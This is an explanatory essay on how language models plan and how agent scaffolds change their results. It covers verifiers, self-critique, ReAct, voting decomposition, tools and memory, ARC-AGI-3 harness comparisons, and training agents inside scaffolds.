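A task can be hard because it needs a long plan or because its description is hard to understand. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separate the two in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They define structural difficulty as the length of the shortest plan, and find that a classical method can estimate it well without solving the task. The method assumes that actions never undo anything, so a block can be on the table and on another block at once, and adds up the estimated number of actions needed to reach each part of the goal. Its ranking of tasks had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking across three domains.

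They then kept the structure fixed and changed only the words. Qwen 2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, attempted the same 40 small Blocksworld tasks each time.

| Share of names replaced | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The shortest plans were the same throughout, so the drop must have come from the vocabulary. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or broke a precondition, so it seems to have lost track of the rules. With 40 tasks, the difference between 37.5% and 40% is a single task, but the overall fall is large. Qwen lost about the same proportion of its successes as DeepSeek-R1 did in Corrêa's test, though the two sets of tasks are too different for a close comparison. Qwen's limit of 2,048 tokens also left it little room to work out what the new names meant, which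 Gemini seems to have done at length.

### Which claims about planning still hold

Models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro can now plan, at least when the task comes with a complete set of rules and any valid plan will do. In 2023 it was reasonable to say that language models couldn't plan, because they failed most tasks with five blocks and nearly all of the disguised ones. Recognising familiar words doesn't fully explain the newer models' success. They might still be relying on familiar structures, but that is less plausible as a full explanation because Gemini didn't identify four of the domains.

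The Apple researchers' broader conclusion, that reasoning models haven't developed general problem-solving abilities for planning, looks too strong for later models. Their observation that accuracy falls steeply with length has held up better, although the length at which this happens keeps changing.

Models still do somewhat worse without meaningful names, and they often miss the shortest plan when parts of a task interfere with each other. The best model in Corrêa's test trailed a classical planner by a wide margin in Rovers and Sokoban. o1-preview had serious trouble recognising impossible tasks, and Corrêa's test didn't measure whether newer models have improved. In all of these tests the model received the rules in writing, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar game has to discover them first.

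Kambhampati's practical advice to validate plans still applies, even though scores have improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks with ordinary names, and no particular plan it writes is guaranteed to work. Checking a plan takes very little computation compared with generating it, so running a validator makes sense for anyone who has the rules in a formal language, whether or not they believe that the model reasons.

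## What each part of a scaffold contributes

One of the simplest scaffolds runs a validator on a model's plans, as Kambhampati recommends. The model's weights don't change, so if the system solves more problems than the model did alone, the improvement must come from extra attempts or from something the surrounding software supplies.

### Sampling with a verifier

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. If it makes 64 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct, called pass@64, is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. A system that uses a perfect verifier to pick out a correct attempt will therefore solve the problem about 96% of the time, even though the verifier adds no answer that the model couldn't already write.

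An imperfect verifier is much less useful. If it passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 51%

More attempts don't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct, because accepted wrong answers increase in proportion to accepted right ones. On a harder problem, which the model solves 1% of the time, only 17% of accepted answers are correct. A verifier is reliable on hard problems only if it accepts wrong answers at a much lower rate than the model produces right ones.

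Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. A scaffold whose verifier rejects half of the correct answers but never accepts a wrong one still finds a solution within 64 attempts about 80% of the time, and more attempts raise that figure.

### LLM-Modulo and the question of credit

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general design for planning on this principle. The model suggests a plan, and a set of critics examines it. Some critics check correctness, as VAL does for PDDL plans, while others judge qualities such as style and may be language models. A controller collects the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every correctness critic accepts the plan or the loop reaches its limit.

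People stay out of this loop because someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the solution without noticing. A language model can draft the rules that the critics apply in each domain, but a human expert has to approve them.

With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics. It reached only about 10% in the version of Blocksworld with misleading words, because the model rarely suggested anything close to a workable plan. The group also tried the design on a travel-planning benchmark, where the best earlier prompting methods had solved 0.7% of tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten rounds of criticism improved that about sixfold, to only about 4%.

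Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model supplies approximate knowledge and plausible guesses, and that only the system as a whole can plan. The critics guarantee that any plan the system accepts is correct according to the rules they were given, but whether it finds a plan depends on the model's suggestions.

Calling the model's suggestions guesses understates its contribution. A validator given random sequences of actions would almost never find a correct plan. If one turns up within 15 suggestions, the model must have eliminated most of the incorrect sequences before the validator checked any. But the model could not verify which suggestion was correct. Whether it was planning depends on whether planning requires verifying that the plan works.

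How much each part contributes also depends on the model and the critics. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans for most of Corrêa's tasks on its only attempt, so for those tasks the validator only confirmed that the plans were valid. Kambhampati and colleagues also allow for critics that use a partial planning program to suggest pieces of a plan. Such a critic does some of the search, so it deserves some of the credit for the result.

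### Self-critique without outside feedback

Many scaffolds ask the model to check its own work instead of building a separate verifier. The model answers, reviews its answer for mistakes and then answers again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this usually lowered accuracy. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

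Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but some of their programs used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers. Self-correction with this check raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense from 75.8% to 89.7%, but self-correction without it lowered accuracy to 41.8%.

Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 produced nine answers per question in total and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%, so the criticism added nothing beyond the benefit of having more answers.

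Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared self-critique with an exact verifier. They gave GPT-4 100 problems each in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, where the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds per problem.

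| Problem | Single answer | Self-critique | Verifier reports right or wrong | Verifier reports the first error | Same prompt up to 15 times, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld with misleading words | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings when asked to check them. So even when it coloured a graph correctly, it would almost certainly discard the answer and go on to a worse one.

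The last column shows results without criticism, where the program repeated the same prompt until the verifier accepted an answer. This worked about as well as detailed feedback on most of the problems. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came mostly from having many guesses and a sound verifier. Blocksworld is an exception that they discuss only briefly. Naming the first error raised the success rate there to 87%, while 25 repetitions of the same prompt reached only 72%. The verifier's messages seem to have helped GPT-4 write better plans in that domain, so the verifier did more than select among plans.

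Newer models check themselves better, at least on problems where checking is easy. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models or model families and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the results. The largest gains were on SAT problems, where the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%. Haiku never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which would be very unlikely if it were revising blindly. In Stechly's earlier test, GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its correct colourings, although a colouring is just as easy to check.

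On questions that are harder to check, the models still replaced many right answers with wrong ones. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Haiku did slightly worse after revision on the multiple-choice part of another reasoning benchmark. In the word game Codenames, Haiku changed its clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell.

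The strongest models gained least from a second pass. They had fewer mistakes to correct, and Stav and colleagues suggest that they may already correct themselves while reasoning. If so, training has taught the models to do some of what the scaffold does. But the study didn't compare versions of one model with and without reasoning training, so it can't show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement. It also didn't test whether revision works better than taking several answers, which debate had failed to do.

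### Thinking between actions

ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, has the model alternate written thoughts with actions. The prompt contains two worked examples in which lines beginning with "think" come between commands such as "go to cabinet 1". The ReAct paper credits the thoughts with helping the model plan.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this claim by changing the examples. They used AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating food or putting a spray bottle on the toilet. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

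| Change to the two examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced with uninformative text | 30.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| One example from another type of task | 28.3% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 0% | 6.6% |

The GPT models did better when the thoughts came all at once, and no worse when the thoughts contained nothing useful. But all three models nearly always failed when neither example matched the type of task, although the tasks share most of their actions. An earlier GPT-3.5 model's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the examples instead of reasoning about the task.

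The evidence for this is strong for the GPT models and weaker for Claude, the best model in the test. Claude solved 18 of 60 tasks with uninformative thoughts, instead of 34, so the content of the thoughts apparently did affect its performance. Claude also needed only one matching example.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version by the same researchers, so it is not an independent replication. The models in the 2024 tests are also old and could write no more than 100 tokens at a time, so the results are weak evidence about a model trained to reason at length before each action.

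None of these changes removed the observations that ReAct collects between actions. In AlfWorld, the player can't see what is in a cabinet without going to it, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't plan the whole task in advance. Much of the value of alternating thought and action may come from these observations.

### Decomposition and voting

Reasoning models had failed at the Tower of Hanoi once it had eight or nine disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe a system that solved it with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They found that fairly small models without reasoning training were good enough.

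The MAKER scaffold makes a separate call to the model for each move. Each prompt contains only what the model needs for that move, and a program takes the move and the information for the next prompt from the model's reply. MAKER samples several answers for each move and accepts the first one to get k votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that show signs of trouble, such as a faulty format, because a badly formatted reply is more likely to contain a wrong move.

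If the model chooses correctly with probability p, and all its mistakes are the same wrong move, the correct move wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose p is 0.99. Without voting, the first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average. With k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million moves, and the system has a 34% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle. With k = 4, the chance rises to 99%, and each move takes only about four calls.

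Voting on whole solutions wouldn't work. At the same error rate, the model would write a correct sequence of 1,000 moves only about four times in 100,000, and the votes would be scattered over many different wrong answers. Splitting the task without voting isn't enough either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when Dellibarda Varela's team tried it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes MAKER's success to combining small steps with redundancy.

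Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition themselves. They say they take the definition of a step as given because they study execution, and they describe finding good decompositions automatically as an open problem. The Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide. A textbook rule determines each move from the current position and the previous move, so no step requires looking ahead. Sokoban does require looking ahead, and some steps would still require it if the game were divided into single pushes.

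Voting also works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If the model chooses correctly only 40% of the time on a step and makes the same mistake the rest of the time, a vote with k = 4 lowers its success rate on that step to about 17%. MAKER therefore makes a model almost perfectly reliable on steps it usually gets right, but can't correct mistakes the model usually makes. It shows that a system can carry out a very long procedure even though the model on its own goes wrong after a few hundred steps, but it doesn't show that the system or the model can devise such a procedure.

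### Tools and memory

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that takes the same time to produce every token can't be reasoning in a principled way on its own, because some questions need far more work than others. A long chain of thought partly overcomes this limit, but the model still has to write each step correctly. Code execution removes much of the remaining difficulty.

When a scaffold includes a Python interpreter, the model chooses the calculation and the interpreter carries it out exactly. For example, 2^10,000 has 3,011 digits. To find their sum in text, a model would have to multiply very large numbers without a mistake. With the interpreter, it can write one line of code and read off the answer.

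An interpreter also makes other methods practical, such as brute-force search. A program can easily try ten million cases one by one, which would be impractical in writing, so a model can find an answer that it cannot derive. But a faulty program can produce a wrong answer just as quickly, so the model needs some way to detect errors.

Saved notes help with a different limit, the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. Anything outside the window is lost unless the scaffold stores it. A model with no storage can't reliably compare two documents that are each longer than its window. If it can save notes or reopen files, it can compare them a page at a time.

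A fixed context window can hold only finitely many texts, so a model that always continues the same text in the same way must eventually repeat itself if it never stops. Giving the model an unlimited store that it can read and write removes this restriction and in principle allows any computation an ordinary computer can do. The number of possible texts is so large, however, that practical limits on memory matter far more than this theoretical one.

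Having a tool doesn't mean a model will use it well. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a command line, Python and a workspace where files persisted. This general agent did worse on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, than an agent whose scaffold was built for those games. The specialised scaffold only prescribed how to organise the work and when to restart, and contained no extra rules or solutions.

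Rodionov then changed the general agent so that a short script restarted lost games, instead of the model deciding whether to. The model could already restart games itself, and its instructions already included the relevant convention. This one change closed 34% to 60% of the gap, depending on the setup.

More experience didn't always help either. In a set of maze games, GPT-5.5 scored lower on the target maze after playing seven tutorial mazes. The tutorials helped GPT-5.6 Sol at one reasoning setting and had mixed effects at a higher one. Rodionov warns that scaffold changes can also alter how much computation the model uses, and the experiments can't separate this effect from better use of the tools.

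### All 32 combinations of five components

Developers often add planning, memory and reflection to the same agent, assuming each will help. Liu (2026) tested this assumption in *More Is Not Always Better* by running every combination of five components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. All but the tools were short instructions in the prompt. The memory instruction, for example, was to keep track of confirmed facts and missing information.

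The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, with a 70-billion-parameter version for comparison. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles. The F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1. The figures below come from single runs of 100 questions.

| Components | HotpotQA, 8B model (F1) | HotpotQA, 70B model (F1) | GSM8K, 8B model (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
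| Tools | 0.284 | 0.369 | 22% |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 | 33% |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.441 | 43% |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.372 | 24% |

Over ten runs on HotpotQA, the smaller model averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. On GSM8K, the best combination, which had three components, solved 43% of the problems, while all five together solved 24%. Reflection lowered the smaller model's score on HotpotQA but raised its score on GSM8K and the larger model's score on HotpotQA, so a component's effect depended on the model and the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 on HotpotQA with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components, which suggests that unnecessary instructions may hurt more capable models less.

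Comparing the full scaffold with the best of 31 smaller ones makes the full scaffold look worse than it is, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. The ten-run result is more convincing. It was still statistically significant, though barely, when Liu left out the run in which the effect first appeared. The GSM8K result comes from one run.

Liu estimated each component's contribution by averaging how much the score changed when it was added, across every possible order of adding the five components. On HotpotQA this average, called a Shapley value, was +0.177 for tools and between −0.029 and +0.028 for each of the others. Planning had the lowest value on both benchmarks.

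The figure for tools is inflated, as Liu partly acknowledges, because the tool component also contained the command for submitting an answer. On GSM8K, the five Shapley values add up to the full scaffold's score of 24%, so the model scored zero with no components. Yet a model of the same size and family solved 37–44% of the harder MATH500 problems in Shao's and Wu's tests. The bare model probably solved some of the GSM8K problems but failed to submit its answers in the required form.

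On GSM8K, adding reflection to tools raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and adding structured reasoning raised it again to 43%. A developer who added components one at a time in this order would therefore have found the best combination, although Liu says they would have missed it. On HotpotQA, adding either reflection or structured reasoning to tools lowered the small model's score, but adding both lowered it much less.

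Each task allowed only four steps of at most 256 tokens. That left few steps in which a plan or notes could help, and writing them may have used up tokens the model needed to answer the question.

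## Changing the scaffold while the model stays fixed

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's weights were the same both times, so the scaffold must account for most of the difference, but whether it added any reasoning is harder to say.

### Games without instructions

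The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. They are two-dimensional, turn-based puzzles with no stated rules or goal. The player has to try actions and watch how the picture changes to work out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win.

The foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and at least two people solved each game. A model's score depends on both completing levels and using few actions compared with human players, so it isn't the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

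ARC Prize, which calls scaffolds "harnesses", now reports results from two of them. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and shortens long conversations by summarising them (compaction). Neither harness gives the model any information about the rules of the games.

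| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the Provider Adapter was at least 35 points ahead at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished more than three times as fast with the Provider Adapter, so the improvement didn't come from giving the model more computation.

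The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The "none" setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from other things the adapter keeps, such as a summary of earlier moves. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

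### The effect of two settings

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the benchmark's official test and 13.3% on its public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

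When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of one game with the new settings, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the programming interface that offers both settings. It also gives no score for either setting alone. But ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a large effect of the same kind, so OpenAI probably did not merely find a favourable way to run the benchmark.

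The discarded reasoning also matters for an earlier analysis of why models failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. ARC Prize found that the models often identified what a single action did but couldn't combine their discoveries. In one game, Opus had identified by the fourth step that one action rotated a container and by the sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to aim the container before pouring.

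The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated one game as similar to Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its actions on that theory. Opus completed the first level of another game on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character, when the game was about pushing and matching shapes. It took the win as confirmation, applied the same rule to the second level and never recovered.

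Kambhampati's account of language models as approximate retrievers would predict these mistakes. The harness may also have caused some of them, because a model that loses its reasons for each move will have trouble connecting two discoveries. But lost reasoning doesn't explain the Breakout mistake well, since a harness that preserved the model's reasoning would also have preserved the false theory.

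Later results suggest that GPT-5.5's near-zero score was not a fixed limit. In Rodionov's tests, a general-purpose agent using GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on the public games at a high reasoning setting. However, that agent could write programs, save files and look at images of the game, and the public games seem somewhat easier than the official ones. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from memory alone.

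### Whether the adapter adds reasoning

There is a reasonable case that the scaffold adds reasoning. Astra can't finish the test with the Standard harness at any reasoning setting, but it nearly always can with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize believes a future AGI, meaning a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should succeed with the Standard harness, where the model has to select what to write down. Selecting what to remember is a large part of learning an unfamiliar game. If the adapter does some of this for the model, it does part of what the benchmark was meant to test.

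The opposing argument is that the adapter only keeps the test from discarding the model's reasoning. It contains no rules, search program or verifier, and everything it carries forward came from the model or the game. The human testers remembered their thoughts between moves, so the Standard harness puts the model at a disadvantage. OpenAI also says it trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, so deleting that reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for.

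The second case seems to better explain where the solutions come from. People had divided the million-move Tower of Hanoi into steps for the model, but nobody did anything like that for Astra. The Standard harness still measures how well a model can manage with only its own notes. Outsiders can't check exactly what the adapter preserves, because the reasoning it passes between calls is hidden even from ARC Prize.

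Changing the model made an even larger difference than changing the harness. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference of 55 points. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which credits the new model with the effect of the new harness. The Next Web admits making this mistake in its launch coverage.

Part of the 55 points may come from better note-taking. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, for example writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. Since the Standard harness keeps only the notes, a model that writes better ones will score higher even if it is no better at discovering rules. We also can't tell from the scores whether pre-training, reinforcement learning or something else made Astra better than Sol.

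On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. Blind search is therefore an unlikely explanation for its success. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI.

In a separate test, Astra could also run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on screen. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, although the model built this part of the scaffold itself.

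### One changed instruction

If a capable model can build what it needs, a developer's scaffold should matter less. Rodionov tested this in September and October 2026 with EnvTraverse, a system for running the same agent in different environments. He tested the scaffold built for ARC-AGI-3 and the script that restarted lost games, as well as a smaller change unrelated to the games.

The general agent's original instruction told it to keep working until it finished. The new one told it to stop and report whenever it met a problem or was unsure how to proceed. These reports went only to a script, which answered each one by reminding the agent of its goal and suggesting that it reread the task description. The original agent received the same reminder if it stopped early, but its instruction gave it less reason to stop.

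| Model and reasoning setting | Original instruction | Stop and report | Stop and report, with scripted restarts | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

Each change raised the average score in every row without giving the model a new fact about the games. The agent already had the information it needed but didn't always use it well.

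More computation could explain part of this, as Rodionov warns, because higher-scoring scaffolds used more tokens. It is a serious rival explanation for GPT-5.5 at the high setting, where adding the scripted restarts tripled the cost. For Sol at the extra-high setting, however, the new instruction raised the score by 6.5 points and the cost by only 2%. Success can also raise the cost, because an agent that gets further plays more levels.

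The instruction raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons on a set of maze games, but its effect on Terminal-Bench, a collection of practical command-line tasks, ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

The better model also gained less from the specialised scaffold. The scaffold outscored the original general agent by 25.6 points with GPT-5.5 at the high setting and by 8.3 points with Sol at the maximum. But Sol had only about 10 points left to gain, and the scaffold added most of them, so these results are weak evidence that scaffolds will stop mattering.

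### Why estimates of the scaffold's effect differ

Other controlled comparisons seem to give contradictory answers. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest effect. It tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, which require an assistant to browse the web, read files and carry out several steps. The first scaffold was the simple ReAct loop, the second wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the third scaffold.

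This 28-point difference excludes runs that failed because of a software bug. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the difference fell to 14 points. The bug arose when agents fetched web pages, so the affected runs may not have been typical. The ReAct agent also had a different web browser and no text editor, so some of its disadvantage may come from its tools rather than how it organised the work. Starace had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and a written plan may help a model more when it can't reason at length first.

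Extra computation is unlikely to explain this result. ReAct averaged 22 tool calls on the harder questions, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two scaffolds, and wrote more text than either. Planning also did not help every model. With the scaffold that planned before acting, Gemini 3.1 Pro got its best result, 86% on the harder questions, but the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% on the easier ones, about 23 points below its best.

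Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Once he removed the runs affected by the bug, this was true among the Claude models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones, Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest gap of all.

In contrast, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found almost no effect from the scaffold. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as simulating molecules and identifying the ions in a solution, across eight scientific fields. They then estimated statistically how well different factors explained success. The language model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the field and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

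The share of variance that scaffolds explain depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. Suppose one scaffold always scores 10 points higher than another, and researchers test both with two models. If the models average 20% and 80%, the scaffold explains about 3% of the variance in the four scores. If they average 75% and 80%, the same 10-point difference explains 80% of the variance.

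The study compared three models of very unequal ability: GPT-4o, which is older and had no reasoning training; Claude Sonnet 4.5; and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The two scaffolds were quite similar, since both ran the model in a loop of tool calls, so the choice of scaffold was unlikely to explain much of the variation. A better model helped far more than switching between these two loops, but this doesn't show that every scaffold has so little effect.

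Ríos-García and colleagues also found that in 68% of runs the agents ignored evidence they had collected. The agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of runs. These figures depend on labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, assigned to the agents' steps.

The researchers then gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. One or two steps improved results on routine work. On harder tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from measurements, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This supports the view that a good start can't replace a missing ability. The researchers conclude that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the agents' reasoning, but they tried too few kinds of scaffold to support such a broad claim.

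Scaffolds with similar total scores can also solve different problems. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source coding agents that all used GPT-4o on 300 real software issues. The best agent solved 147 issues, and 52 were solved by all five. Together the agents solved 184, so the same model in other scaffolds solved 37 issues that the best agent missed.

Hao et al. conclude that scaffolds determine what a model can do, but some of the 37 may be due to luck. An agent with a 20% chance of solving an issue on each try has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five tries. Five runs of the best scaffold might therefore also have solved many more than 147 issues, but Hao et al. don't report that comparison. The combined total measures coverage across five attempts, much like pass@5.

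In the main experiment in *ReCreate*, a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, read records of attempts by a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, and rewrote the weaker model's prompts, tools and stored advice. GPT-5-mini then averaged 66.2% across 13 tests, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative method. When GPT-5-mini did the rewriting instead, the new scaffolds did not beat human designs in most fields. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the stronger model's understanding, which the scaffold passed to the weaker model, as distillation might have done.

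Other improvements of this kind involve hardly any reasoning. Hao and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes submitted an empty set of changes because they had saved their work incorrectly. Adding a check before submission raised one agent's success rate by more than 2%.

These comparisons are compatible because they answer different questions. Starace found that one model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold, while Ríos-García found that the choice among three unequal models mattered much more than the choice between two similar scaffolds. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers state exactly what they are comparing, and keep the scaffold fixed when comparing models. When comparing finished agents, they can let each developer choose a scaffold, but then a higher score may not mean a better model.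 There is less evidence on whether a scaffold widens coverage. Ríos-García's team measured pass@5 on parts of the tasks, and it fell similarly with both scaffolds as the work moved from looking up facts to checking results. Hao's combined total suggests that a scaffold might widen coverage, but it doesn't rule out luck.

### Training inside a scaffold

Developers can also apply reinforcement learning while the model works inside a scaffold. Each rollout is then a whole session, and a verifier scores the final outcome. Training reinforces what the model wrote in successful sessions, including its tool calls.

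This may widen coverage more than RLVR on single answers does, because a tool can return information that the model couldn't have predicted, such as an error message that identifies the faulty line. A model that learns to get such information could reach solutions it would almost never write unaided. Yue and colleagues also expect more from interactive training than from current RLVR.

But the model can receive the same error message before training if it runs in the same scaffold. Given enough attempts, it might use the message correctly, in which case training has only made a good session more likely. The model also has more chances to make mistakes in a long session, so it may never complete a hard task and earn its first reward.

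A fair test would compare pass@k for the starting model and the trained model in the same scaffold, with the same limits. None of the agent studies discussed here does this, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning inside agent loops widens coverage.

Better evidence exists on whether training in one scaffold carries over to others. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) built software that connects any model to any of several coding scaffolds. They tested four open models that other teams had fine-tuned as coding agents, along with the models those teams had started from. The table gives the share of 500 software issues that each model solved in one attempt.

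| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (starting model) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
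| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model learned from sessions recorded in OpenHands and scored 29 points lower in mini-swe-agent, a very simple scaffold. Thangarajah et al. attribute such drops to fine-tuning, because the starting models' scores vary by fewer points. However, Qwen3-32B lost a larger share of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent (72%) than the Nebius model did (59%). Some scaffolds are probably harder for all these models to use.

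Much of what the models learned carried over to other scaffolds. Fine-tuned models beat their starting models in 15 of the 16 comparisons in the table, but the gain was often smaller in an unfamiliar scaffold. The Nebius model beat its starting model by 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent.

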